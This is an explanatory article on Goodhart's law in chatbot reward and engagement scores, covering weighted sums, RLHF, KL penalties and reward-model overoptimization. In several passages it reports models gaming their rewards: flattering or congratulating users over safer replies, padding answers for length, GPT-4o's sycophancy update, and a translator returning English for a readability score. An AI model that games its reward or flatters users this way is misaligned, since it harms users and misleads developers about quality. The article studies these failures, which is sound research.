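# Goodhart's law in composite safety and engagement scores for chatbots

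## Composite scores and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. It began as a remark about monetary policy. It matters for chatbots because chatbot companies have to turn a vague goal, replies that people like and that don't harm them, into something a computer can calculate. They often use a single number that combines several others.

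Suppose a chatbot drafts a few replies to every message and sends the one with the highest score. The score is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1: a prediction of how likely the user is to write back, and a safety rating from a classifier, a model that here sorts text into harmless and harmful. A user writes that she has stopped taking her prescribed medicine and feels wonderful. One draft warns her that some medicines are dangerous to stop abruptly and suggests that she call her doctor today. It gets 0.40 for engagement and 0.95 for safety, an average of 0.675. Another draft congratulates her on listening to her body and asks how the rest of her week went. It gets 0.75 and 0.80, an average of 0.775, so the chatbot sends it, even though it is the worse reply for her. The numbers are invented, but this could happen without any malfunction. She probably will write back, and the congratulation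 contains no phrase that a harm classifier would normally catch.

The designers' *goal* here is a user who is helped and not harmed. No instrument can measure this directly from a conversation, so they use *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for the goal. A *composite score* is a single number computed from such measurements, called its *components*, with a formula the designers choose. The formula is usually a weighted sum, such as the average above, which weights the components equally.

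Designers have a decent reason to combine components, since a chatbot can easily score well on a single one with poor replies. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), a report on a family of dialogue models at Google, describes a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". Human raters judged 70% of its answers sensible, a higher share than for some large dialogue models. Google's researchers therefore also rated whether a reply was specific to the conversation, and later whether it was interesting. A trick that raises one component may lower another, so a composite score can be somewhat harder to game than its parts. But this helps only to the extent that the components fail in different ways, and in the medicine example both components missed the same thing.

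### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Charles Goodhart, a British economist and former chief adviser to the Bank of England, stated the law in a 1975 article on monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give his original wording: a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A central bank might notice that a measure of the money supply moves with the wider economy, and try to steer the economy by controlling that measure. As a University of Cambridge note on the law explains, financial institutions can then devise new types of asset, and the old relationship no longer holds. The best-known version of the law is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the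 auditing of British universities, restating a formulation by Keith Hoskin.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached much the same idea, probably earlier, since versions of his law go back to 1969. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits the two men with independent discoveries and puts Campbell first. Campbell held that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. His example was school testing: once scores are the aim of teaching, they become a worse measure of what pupils know, and the teaching gets worse too. Goodhart's sentence covers only the first effect, that the measure becomes less informative. Both effects matter for chatbots, because a score can stop showing whether replies help, and the developer's pursuit of it can make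 the replies worse.

In Goodhart's terms, the regularity here is a correlation between the score and the goal. Among replies that nobody has selected for their score, the ones users like may well be more helpful on average. Selecting hard for the score produces replies unlike these, and the correlation may or may not hold among them. Strathern's wording suggests that it never does, which overstates the case. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a metric that can improve a system at first, but that people then push until further optimisation is useless or harmful. They also distinguish several mechanisms that go by the name Goodhart's law.

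### How a score comes to shape replies

Many of the scores in question come from a *reward model*, a model trained on human judgements or user behaviour to give a reply a score. The common recipe starts from comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to put a number on either. Annotators read a conversation and two possible replies, A and B, and pick one. The reward model assigns each reply a number, r(A) and r(B), and a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference into a probability:

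P(annotator picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that this formula gives a high probability to the replies annotators picked. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. It is roughly 0.13 if the model scored the chosen reply two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if two points lower. After many thousands of comparisons, the model can score replies that no annotator has seen.

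Only differences between replies to the same conversation enter this calculation. Adding ten points to the score of every reply in one conversation would not change training, so the same score can mean different things in different conversations. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's work on AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tried to use low average scores to find difficult prompts, but the scores often reflected style, such as length, instead.

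In the same report, the latest Meta reward model in the comparison agreed with annotators on 74.6% of choices about finished conversations and 65.0% of choices they made while chatting live. On data collected after a model's training, agreement dropped to roughly 55 to 60% for finished conversations and 50 to 55% for live ones, where random guessing would get 50%. Meta's reward model is thus an imperfect proxy for the annotators' judgement and becomes less accurate on newer data, and that judgement is itself a proxy for whether the user was helped.

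A reward model can also learn from user behaviour instead of comparisons. It is then usually a classifier that estimates the probability of some action, such as the user reacting to the reply with a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built such a classifier for the Meta AI assistant, where about one message in a thousand received a heart.

A chatbot can be treated as a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the training program draws replies from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a reward model provides the scores. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps: train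 a language model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective" and says the optimisation therefore needs a constraint.

That something is normally a penalty on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the policy it started from. For each reply, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, then average over replies in proportion to how often the new policy gives them:

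KL = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) )

Here p(y) is the probability of reply y under the new policy and q(y) is its probability under the old one. Suppose there are only two possible replies and the old policy gives each half the time. If training changes nothing, the divergence is zero. If training moves the split to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If the new policy gives only one of the replies, it reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. The divergence doesn't depend on which reply is better, so a 90% and 10% split in favour of the worse reply also gives 0.37. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β is a number the developers choose. A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the old one. In Meta's character models, the penalty measures distance from a running average of earlier versions of the model, so the point of comparison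 changes during training.

*Best-of-n selection* needs no training. The program draws n replies from the model, scores them and sends the one with the highest score. When n is 1, the score has no influence, and as n grows, the reply sent comes from higher in the range of scores. Rejection sampling, a closely related method, trains the model on the selected replies so that it learns to produce on the first attempt what it previously produced only as the best of several. Han and colleagues trained on the best of four in this way.

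### Three places where a score acts

The training reward matters most of the three because it alters every later reply. Nie and colleagues describe a "composite reward signal" that combines a preference model, trained on annotators' comparisons, with auxiliary models that predict what users will do. They rely mainly on the preference model because the behavioural data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. They kept only two behavioural predictions, whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes and whether the user gives a thumbs-up, and used them to select examples for rejection sampling. They regard how best to use such signals in reinforcement learning as an open question.

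A score can also act later, as a filter on candidate replies while the user waits. The LaMDA report gives an actual formula for this. The system generates several candidates, discards those whose predicted safety falls below a threshold, and ranks the remainder by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the model's own estimate of how raters would judge the reply. A candidate with estimates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 scores 3.6. One with 0.7, 0.9 and 0.7 scores 3.7 and wins, although it is less likely to make sense, and although sensibleness has three times the weight of either other component. Thoppilan and colleagues chose the factor of three because it worked well across their metrics. Safety does not enter the sum, so no amount of interest can buy back a reply that failed the threshold.

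Companies rely heavily on the *A/B test* to choose which version of the model to release. The company assigns users at random to two groups, gives one the new version and the other the current one, and compares what the groups do. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the model. Meta's character team typically gave each group 10% of traffic and read the results after a week. They reported breadth, the average share of periods in which a user engaged at all, and depth, the average amount of engagement among those who did. Of the eight versions they deployed after the public launch in July 2024, seven raised both.

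A team that uses A/B tests to keep the versions that raise engagement, and builds the next version on top of them, is optimising engagement, even if engagement never appears in the training reward. The steps are large and slow and nobody computes a gradient, but the tests are not a neutral check on the training. A reward model can also be used at this stage. Han and colleagues found that the average predicted rate of heart reactions on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in the real rate across ten past versions. They suggested blocking any release predicted to lower the rate. They also wanted separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, because the prediction alone mostly captures a positive tone.

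### What companies have published

Weights are rarely published, but Han and colleagues report theirs. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and compared results with the heart-reaction model weighted at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The helpfulness model scored replies to instruction and reasoning prompts, the safety model scored replies to prompts written to provoke harm, and the heart-reaction model scored replies to prompts from real users, so no single reply received a combined score. The weights set how strongly each objective affected the parameters of the one language model that all three objectives were changing.

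Other accounts give no numbers. Nie and colleagues name the ingredients of their reward but not its weights. They describe safety as a separate system, in which classifiers reject unsafe prompts and replies, and a new version must pass automated evaluation and adversarial testing before deployment. The companion app Chai has used a reward model trained on engagement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes ChatGPT's behaviour partly to the "relative weighting" of several reward signals, but doesn't give the weights. For most commercial chatbots, then, an outsider cannot work out how much predicted engagement would offset a given loss of safety, or whether the system allows that trade-off.

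Some systems have no explicit formula. A company may train on one set of signals, filter replies with another, and decide whether to release a version in a meeting where people look at a dozen charts. This process is not strictly a composite score, and it lets someone object that a number looks wrong, but it still involves a trade-off. If the people in the meeting approve a version that is slightly worse on safety and clearly better on engagement, they have implicitly weighted one against the other without recording the weights.

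## How a weighted sum trades safety against engagement

A weighted sum lets gains in engagement make up for losses in safety, at a rate set by the ratio of the two weights. If a composite score is 0.6 × engagement + 0.4 × safety, a reply that loses 0.3 of safety needs only 0.2 more engagement to keep the same score, and any further gain in engagement raises it. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, a statistical study of indices such as university league tables, call sums like this "compensatory" because strength in one dimension makes up for weakness in another. That may be acceptable in a league table, but in a chatbot it means that enough engagement offsets any loss of safety. Capping both scales at 1 limits the engagement available, but at these weights there is still enough to offset a total loss of safety. The most engaging reply possible, with a safety score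 of zero, gets 0.6, while a perfectly safe reply that nobody answers gets 0.4.

### Two conversations and one set of weights

In the two conversations below, engagement E and safety S both run from 0 to 1, and all numbers are invented. In the first, a user is stopping her medication. Reply A warns her that this can be dangerous, tells her to see a doctor and says nothing more. Reply B gives the same warning, asks why she wants to stop and offers to help her work out what to tell her doctor. Reply C congratulates her on trusting her own body. The designers want B, because they think A is so curt that she will close the app and stop the medication anyway. B gets a slightly lower safety score than A because it keeps talking about the drug.

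In the second conversation, a man who has spent most of two nights talking to the chatbot writes that nobody else understands him. In reply D, the chatbot tells him to get some sleep and ring a friend in the morning. In reply F, it promises that it will always be there for him and asks what else is on his mind. Here the designers want D, although it will probably end the conversation.

The table shows each reply's total at three safety weights. The engagement weight is 1 minus the safety weight, and the winning reply for each prompt is in bold.

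| Prompt and reply | E | S | Total, safety weight 0.4 | Total, safety weight 0.6 | Total, safety weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, A (curt warning) | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.69 | **0.82** |
| 1, B (warning and help) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.68 | **0.72** | 0.76 |
| 1, C (congratulation) | 0.95 | 0.40 | **0.73** | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 2, D (sleep, ring a friend) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.52 | **0.66** |
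| 2, F (always here for you) | 0.80 | 0.50 | **0.68** | **0.62** | 0.56 |

With weights of 0.6 on engagement and 0.4 on safety, the sum ranks C and F highest, though each is the worst reply in its conversation. A developer who notices C in testing might raise the safety weight to 0.6, which fixes the first conversation but not the second. Raising it to 0.8 fixes the second, but then the woman gets the curt warning.

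No single safety weight selects both B and D. If the safety weight is w, the engagement weight is 1 − w. B beats C when 0.40w is greater than 0.35(1 − w), which means w is above about 0.47. B beats A when 0.30(1 − w) is greater than 0.15w, which means w is below about 0.67. D beats F only when 0.30w is greater than 0.70(1 − w), which means w is above 0.70. B therefore needs a safety weight between about 0.47 and 0.67, which is too low for D.

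Preferring B to A means giving up 0.15 of safety for 0.30 of engagement, or two points of engagement for each point of safety. Preferring D to F means turning down 0.70 of engagement to keep 0.30 of safety, or about 2.3 points for each point. A weighted sum trades the two scores at a fixed rate, so any weights that rank B above A must also rank F above D. The designers can consistently hold both preferences because, unlike a fixed weight, they value a tenth of a point of safety differently at different places on the scale. Between 0.95 and 0.80 the replies are all fine, so losing a little safety matters little, but between 0.80 and 0.50 they start to hurt people.

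### Weight times spread

Designers can also misjudge how much a component matters by looking at its weight. A component affects which reply is chosen only to the extent that its score differs between replies. If every reply had a safety score of 0.9, engagement scores alone would determine the choice, even with 99% of the weight on safety.

A rough measure of a component's influence is its weight times its standard deviation, the typical distance of its values from their average. Suppose engagement scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, and safety scores have one of 0.05 because the classifier rates nearly everything as harmless. With weights of 0.6 for engagement and 0.4 for safety, engagement has an influence of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and safety has an influence of 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. Engagement therefore has 7.5 times the influence of safety, although the designers intended 1.5 times. To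 give the two components equal influence, they would need weights of about 0.83 for safety and 0.17 for engagement.

Builders of public indices have the same problem. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who rates her staff on publications, teaching and administration with equal weights. If publications have a variance of 7, the other two have a variance of 1, and all three are uncorrelated, publications account for 78% of the variation in the total. (The paper prints 1.6% for each of the others, but the shares must add up to 100%, so each should be 11%.) Rescaling the variables to equal variance helps, but correlation can bring the distortion back. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for each of them and 0.23 for publications. A chatbot score with two engagement signals and one safety signal could easily be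 distorted in the same way, since users who write back a lot probably also leave more thumbs-up. When Paruolo and colleagues examined six real indices, the stated weights hardly ever matched the actual influence, and in most cases no set of positive weights would have produced the importance the developers had announced.

How much a model learns from each reward in training depends on that reward's spread. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples a group of replies to the same prompt, adds up the rewards for each reply, and grades each total by how many standard deviations it is above or below the group's average. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai et al., 2025) proves that, for large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between any one reward and this grade is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of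 the total. With the numbers above, the correlation is 0.99 for engagement and 0.13 for safety, so the model would learn almost nothing about safety even though safety nominally makes up 40% of the score.

They also tested this on real models, though on translation rather than chat. They trained three small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another, more variable, for readability. In the model based on Llama 3.2, average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A separate judge model, which played no part in the training, preferred the result to the original model's translation only 35.6% of the time. In one example, the trained model returned a simple English sentence instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. Accuracy also fell in the other two models, but the judge still preferred their new translations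 on balance.

Ichihara and colleagues' proposed fix is to standardise each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. With it, the Llama model gained slightly on both measures and won 68.8% of comparisons. But this has a drawback for safety scores, which should barely differ on most prompts because every draft is about equally harmless. If four versions of a soup recipe score between 0.981 and 0.984, dividing by the spread turns a meaningless difference into a large one. Standardising also gives every component equal influence, which may not be what anyone wanted.

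A wide spread in a term's scores can itself be a sign that the term is unreliable. Safety scores are often sums of ratings on several rules, covering matters such as privacy or discrimination, and developers often weight the rules equally. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of replies on ten such rules, then checked how often the reply rated higher on each rule was the one people had preferred. Rules whose ratings were scattered more evenly over the scale were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.96 on one dataset and −0.84 on another. The paper measures scatter by entropy, which usually rises with standard deviation, so equal weights may well give the least reliable rules the most influence. Li and colleagues instead give the scattered rules lower weights, and report better results on a standard test of safety judgements.

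### Adding a term

Composite scores tend to gain terms over time, as teams find new signals that seem informative and add them to a score that already works tolerably. The old terms don't change, so it is natural to assume that they still prevent whatever they prevented before.

Suppose the existing score, with a weight of 1, gives a flattering reply 0.3 less than a plain one. The team adds a signal from user ratings that gives the flattering reply 0.5 more, with weight v. The flattering reply's overall advantage is now 0.5v − 0.3, which is −0.05 at v = 0.5 and +0.05 at v = 0.7. Once v passes 0.6, the flattering reply scores higher. The old term still penalizes flattery by the same amount, so inspecting it alone would not reveal the problem. If the team keeps the weights summing to 1, so that the old weight shrinks as the new one grows, the crossover comes at v = 0.375. OpenAI's account of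 the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which added a signal based on thumbs-up ratings, describes a failure of this general kind.

One protection is to keep the new term too small to overturn a large difference in the old score. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a paper on training AI systems that search for information, uses a main score for how well the final answer matches the correct one and a bonus for progress in finding the right documents. Both run from 0 to 1, and the bonus has a weight of 0.25, so a perfect answer always outranks a worthless one, even if the worthless one came from a better search. Before training, the researchers also tested several possible weights on thousands of saved attempts and counted *rank reversals*, pairs of attempts whose order the bonus reversed. A chatbot team could run the same check on old conversations with little effort before adding an engagement signal.

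However, the cap protects only against large reversals. With a weight of 0.25, the flattery signal above adds 0.125, which is too little to offset a penalty of 0.3 but enough to offset one of 0.1. Adding a quarter of the engagement score to the safety score ranks the replies in the table in the same order as a safety weight of 0.8. With either formula, the chatbot avoids C and F and sends the curt warning.

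*Beyond Outcome Rewards* notes that when all the attempts in a group have the same main score, the bonus still provides a learning signal. It is then the only signal, and its weight cancels out under GRPO's formula, because the weight multiplies both a reply's lead over the average and the standard deviation that divides it. This is useful for a search system, since the model can learn something from five equally bad answers. But in a chatbot, whenever the safety classifier gives every draft the same score, training follows engagement at full strength, no matter how small a weight the designers gave it.

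### Averages over many users

In a weighted sum, higher engagement can make up for lower safety within a single reply. Training and A/B tests average scores over many conversations, so higher engagement from some users can also make up for lower safety for others.

Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises engagement by 0.02 in every conversation. In one conversation in a thousand, it also encourages someone's dangerous plan, and the safety score for that conversation drops from 0.9 to 0.1. Average safety falls by 0.0008. With weights of 0.6 for engagement and 0.4 for safety, the composite score gains 0.012 from engagement and loses 0.00032 from safety, so the gain is more than 37 times the loss. The new version therefore scores higher, even though it encourages a thousand people's dangerous plans in every million conversations.

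A chatbot's average safety score can rise even as it becomes much less safe in rare conversations. A version that scores 0.92 in 999 conversations out of a thousand and 0.05 in the last has an average of about 0.919, so it looks safer than a version that scores 0.90 in every conversation. It would also meet a minimum requirement for average safety, which a later section discusses.

Part of the problem is that if safety is scored from 0 to 1, harm to one user in a thousand lowers the average by at most 0.001, whether the harm is an insult or a death. The designers could let the score for severe harm run to −100 or −10,000. Rare disasters would then lower the sum noticeably, provided the classifier recognised them, but somebody would have to choose the number. That raises the question of whether a single number can express what the designers want at all.

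### Is a single number enough?

Many researchers in reinforcement learning think a single score can represent both safety and engagement, and that failures show only that somebody chose the score badly. Their view draws on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the more ambitious claim that maximising reward could account for intelligence itself. It also says that a scalar (single-number) reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", and lists thumbs-up feedback as one way people can supply reward. The paper treats learning with several separate objectives as a special case that a solution to the general problem would cover.

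Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what has to be true of someone's preferences for the hypothesis to hold. The preferences range over histories, meaning records of everything that happened, and over gambles between histories. Four of the conditions come from the classical theory of rational choice:

- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two options, if only to be indifferent between them.
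- *Transitivity*: anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- *Independence*: a preference for X over Y survives when each comes with the same chance of some third outcome.
- *Continuity*: given a good, a middling and a bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad one is exactly as attractive as the middling one.

A fifth condition restricts how preferences carry over from one step to the next, so that rewards for single steps can add up to the right total. Bowling and colleagues prove that a suitable scalar reward exists if and only if all five conditions hold. So if the designers' preferences meet these conditions, each history can be given a single score that matches the designers' ranking.

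Such a number does exist for the two conversations. Each reply's score is its engagement, minus three times the shortfall if its safety is below 0.8. A gets 0.30, B gets 0.60 and C gets 0.95 − 1.20 = −0.25. D gets 0.10 and F gets 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10. This score picks B and D, which no weighted sum with fixed weights could do. The defenders are right that a scalar suffices here, but the fault lay in the decision to use a weighted sum, not in the weights. The theorem guarantees that some function of the whole history will work, but gives no reason to expect that function to be a weighted sum of the two or three measurements a company happens to have.

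In *Scalar reward is not enough*, a direct reply to Silver and colleagues, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) start from this weakness of weighted sums. They point out that no set of linear weights will ever select certain good compromises. B is nearly such a compromise. If its engagement score were 0.45 instead of 0.60, it would still be more engaging than A and safer than C. But it would beat A only with a safety weight below 0.5 and C only with one above about 0.56, so no weight could make it win, even one chosen for that prompt alone. This is a weak objection to scalars in general, since the shortfall formula still gives B the highest score, but it is a good objection to the composite scores that people usually build.

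A *lexicographic* order allows no trade between safety and anything else. It ranks options by safety first and uses other qualities only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. In general, no scalar can represent such an order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) traces the difficulty to continuity, which requires accepting a small enough chance of the worst outcome in return for a better one. Somebody who thinks that no amount of good conversation is worth any chance of a user's death will not accept that gamble. The paper shows that such a person needs two numbers, compared in order: the probability of avoiding the disaster, then the expected value of everything else if it doesn't happen.

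Probably few chatbot designers hold this view, whatever they say in public. Every reply carries some small risk, and under a strict lexicographic order any reduction in that risk would justify any loss of usefulness. If the safety scores in the table stand for the chance of avoiding disaster, the order selects D, but it also selects A over B, because 0.95 is more than 0.80. The designers in the example want to secure a decent level of safety and then consider other things. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where no trade-off is acceptable, and that such cases may be less common in practice. Rejecting any reply with a safety score below 0.75 (a *gate*, examined later) and sending the most engaging of the rest would select both B and D.

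Requirements on averages depart further from the theory because, as Bowling and colleagues show, they can violate independence as well as continuity. In the medication example, a company that maximises engagement subject to an average safety of at least 0.6 must prefer always sending B to always sending C, which averages 0.40. But if it sends A half the time, it can send C the other half and still average 0.675, so it now prefers C to B for that half. A defender of scalar rewards could call this incoherent, and it is also fairly disturbing because the people who get C still receive a reply that scores only 0.40 for safety.

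Two more of the theory's conditions are stronger than they look. Completeness requires the designers to have a view on every possible trade between, say, a user's privacy and her physical safety. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject the idea that some values have no common measure. The condition about time matters because many systems score one reply at a time. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks no reward based only on the current situation can express. Compliments are a plausible case if the score is based only on the latest reply, since a user may be pleased by the first and misled by the fiftieth. A score based on the whole conversation could distinguish the two.

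Vamplew and colleagues also make a practical case that doesn't depend on any theorem. They argue that separate objectives are easier to specify than a single number that captures everything, that the engineers who fix the trade-off are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers, and that priorities change after release. They would rather have the system learn a range of policies for different trade-offs and let an accountable person choose among them and revise the choice later. They also think separate objectives make failures easier to diagnose. In the table, with a safety weight of 0.4, B and F both total 0.68, though one is the best reply to its prompt and the other the worst. The difference is visible in the separate scores, which are 0.60 for engagement and 0.80 for safety in B, and 0.80 and 0.50 in F. But a company can train on a single number and still record its parts, so this is mainly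 an argument against discarding the separate scores.

Neither side's argument helps much when the measurements are wrong. The congratulatory reply in the previous section's medicine example scored 0.80 for safety, so the shortfall formula would leave its engagement score of 0.75 unchanged, and a safety gate at 0.75 would let it through. Reply B had the same safety score but an engagement score of 0.60, so it would lose to the congratulatory reply under any formula that ranks the more engaging reply higher when safety scores are equal.

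## What happens when a flawed score is optimised harder

A developer can optimise a score harder by drawing more candidate replies before choosing one, by training for longer, or by running more rounds of A/B tests. When the score is flawed, results on the real goal may keep improving, level off, or improve for a while and then end up worse than they started. The outcome depends mostly on the kind of error in the score and how that error relates to the goal.

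Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways a proxy can fail into four variants. In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. In *extremal* Goodhart, very high scores occur only in unusual conditions, where the proxy's earlier relationship with the goal no longer holds. In *causal* Goodhart, somebody raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. In *adversarial* Goodhart, somebody with other aims exploits the proxy. The variants often occur together, and all four could easily affect a single chatbot.

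### Selecting for lucky errors

Suppose a user's rating reflects the quality of the reply plus some noise, such as the user's mood. The noise averages out over thousands of ordinary replies, but not among the top-rated 1%, because a reply is most likely to rank that high if it was both good and lucky. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid it.

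A composite score contains errors from all its components. Let a reply's score T be the sum of its true value V, the engagement component's error E and the safety component's error S, with the weights already multiplied in and each part measured from its own average. If V, E and S are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 4 and 0.25, the variance of T is 5.25.

To find how much true value a high score implies, look for the number b that makes V − bT uncorrelated with T. Since V is independent of the two errors, its covariance with T is simply its own variance, so b has to satisfy Var(V) − b·Var(T) = 0. This gives

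b = Var(V) / Var(T) = 1 / 5.25

V − bT is uncorrelated with T, and because the variables are jointly normal, it is also independent of T. It therefore averages zero at any given score, so the average of V at that score is bT. The same steps work for E and S, so each part's expected share of a high score is its share of the variance. A reply that scores 5.25 points above the mean contains on average 1 point of true value, 4 points of engagement error and 0.25 points of safety error. About one reply in ninety scores at least that high. Such replies are better than average, but anyone who took the score at face value would expect more than five times the improvement.

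Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same equation and point out that if this is the only thing wrong with a score, the goal always rises with the score. In the example, sending the highest-scoring reply gains 0.45 points of true value on average when there are 4 replies to choose from, 0.77 when there are 16 and 1.41 when there are 1,000. A perfect score would gain 1.03, 1.77 and 3.24, so the flawed one delivers about 44% of the available improvement however many replies the company chooses from. Halving the typical size of the engagement error would raise that share to 67%, while removing the safety error altogether would raise it only to 45%.

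The score becomes less informative as selection gets harder. Its correlation with true value is 0.44 across all replies but only about 0.15 among replies that score above 5.25, and it keeps falling towards zero as the threshold rises. The measure stops being a good measure, as Strathern's version of the law predicts, but the goal keeps improving. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this combination *benign* Goodhart in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. *Weak* Goodhart is their term for when the goal gets stuck below its maximum, and *strong* Goodhart for when optimisation pushes the goal to its minimum.

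The result in this example depends heavily on the errors being independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow the error to depend on the goal, and prove that the normal case stays benign as long as the goal varies more than the error. Here the error varies far more, with a variance of 4.25 against 1. If worse replies tend to get more generous errors, as might happen when flattery sways both the user and the classifier, a correlation below about −0.49 between value and error is enough to reverse the result. A higher score then means a worse reply on average, starting from the very first selection. With normal errors the relationship between score and value is a straight line, so it can't produce a goal that first improves and then deteriorates. That pattern requires the relationship to change as scores get higher.

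### Heavy tails

Harder optimisation can change where the high scores come from. Suppose true value is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the score matches it perfectly, except that a classifier glitch adds 100 points to one reply in a thousand, regardless of quality. Replies that score above 2 have an average true value of 2.27, because good replies still outnumber those with the glitch. Above 3, the average drops to 1.89. Above 4, it is 0.13, because almost no reply is good enough to score that high without the glitch.

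The glitch is a crude version of a *heavy-tailed* error, meaning an error whose probability of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. If the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is enormous, it is probably because one of them is extreme, not because both are fairly large. Chatbot message counts are plausibly heavy-tailed, because a few people write thousands of messages and most write a handful.

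*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result for scores that are the sum of true value and an independent error, when only replies scoring above a threshold are selected. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of true value, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected replies returns to the average of all replies. The selected replies then have very high scores but are no better on average than replies chosen at random. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected replies instead grows without limit. The paper also proves that with heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the original model, so a KL penalty alone may not prevent this failure.

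They then checked whether real reward models behave this way. They scored 30,000 random strings with two open models, including the 7-billion-parameter Starling, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though Starling's distribution for random strings was ambiguous. A deliberate search for strings that Starling would overrate found nothing close to the extreme scores the theorem requires. The best string scored about 2.2, compared with a base of 0.3, and the chat model would almost never have written it.

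This is moderately reassuring, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality. They also note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophe, so a component that cannot exceed 1 is safer in this respect than a raw count of messages or minutes.

The emphasis on tails comes from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), which proved that the shape of the error's tail decides whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi complicate this with an example in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger where the goal is smaller. The expected goal then falls to zero, its minimum, as the score threshold rises. Oddly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling an already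 high threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter when the tail parameter is 3, and to about an eighth when it is 4 (a lighter tail). The rule that heavy tails are dangerous and light tails are fine therefore applies to errors that are independent of the goal, and a chatbot developer has no particular reason to expect that independence.

### Outside the familiar range

Extremal Goodhart can occur without noise. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The model may learn to reward length even at lengths where more words no longer help. They had seen this in practice, with optimised models writing very long answers when short ones would have been preferable.

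Suppose a reply's quality is 2w − w²/4, where w is its length in hundreds of words, and all the training examples are between 50 and 200 words long. A straight line fits the quality of those examples to within 0.15, so ordinary tests would not reveal a problem. Optimising against the line makes replies steadily longer. Their quality rises to a peak of 4 at 400 words, then falls to zero at 800 words, where the line predicts about 11. Designers of composite rewards sometimes estimate where quality peaks for each component, called its *proxy point*, and stop rewarding increases beyond it.

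Manheim and Garrabrant call this *model insufficiency*, where the relationship was the same everywhere but the data covered too little of it. They distinguish it from a *change in regime*, where the relationship itself changes beyond some boundary. The relationship between return visits and benefit to the user may change in this way. A person who opens a companion app twice a week probably benefits from it, and one who opens it every day may benefit more. Someone who opens it forty times a day may well be in trouble, and no amount of data about the twice-a-week users would show that.

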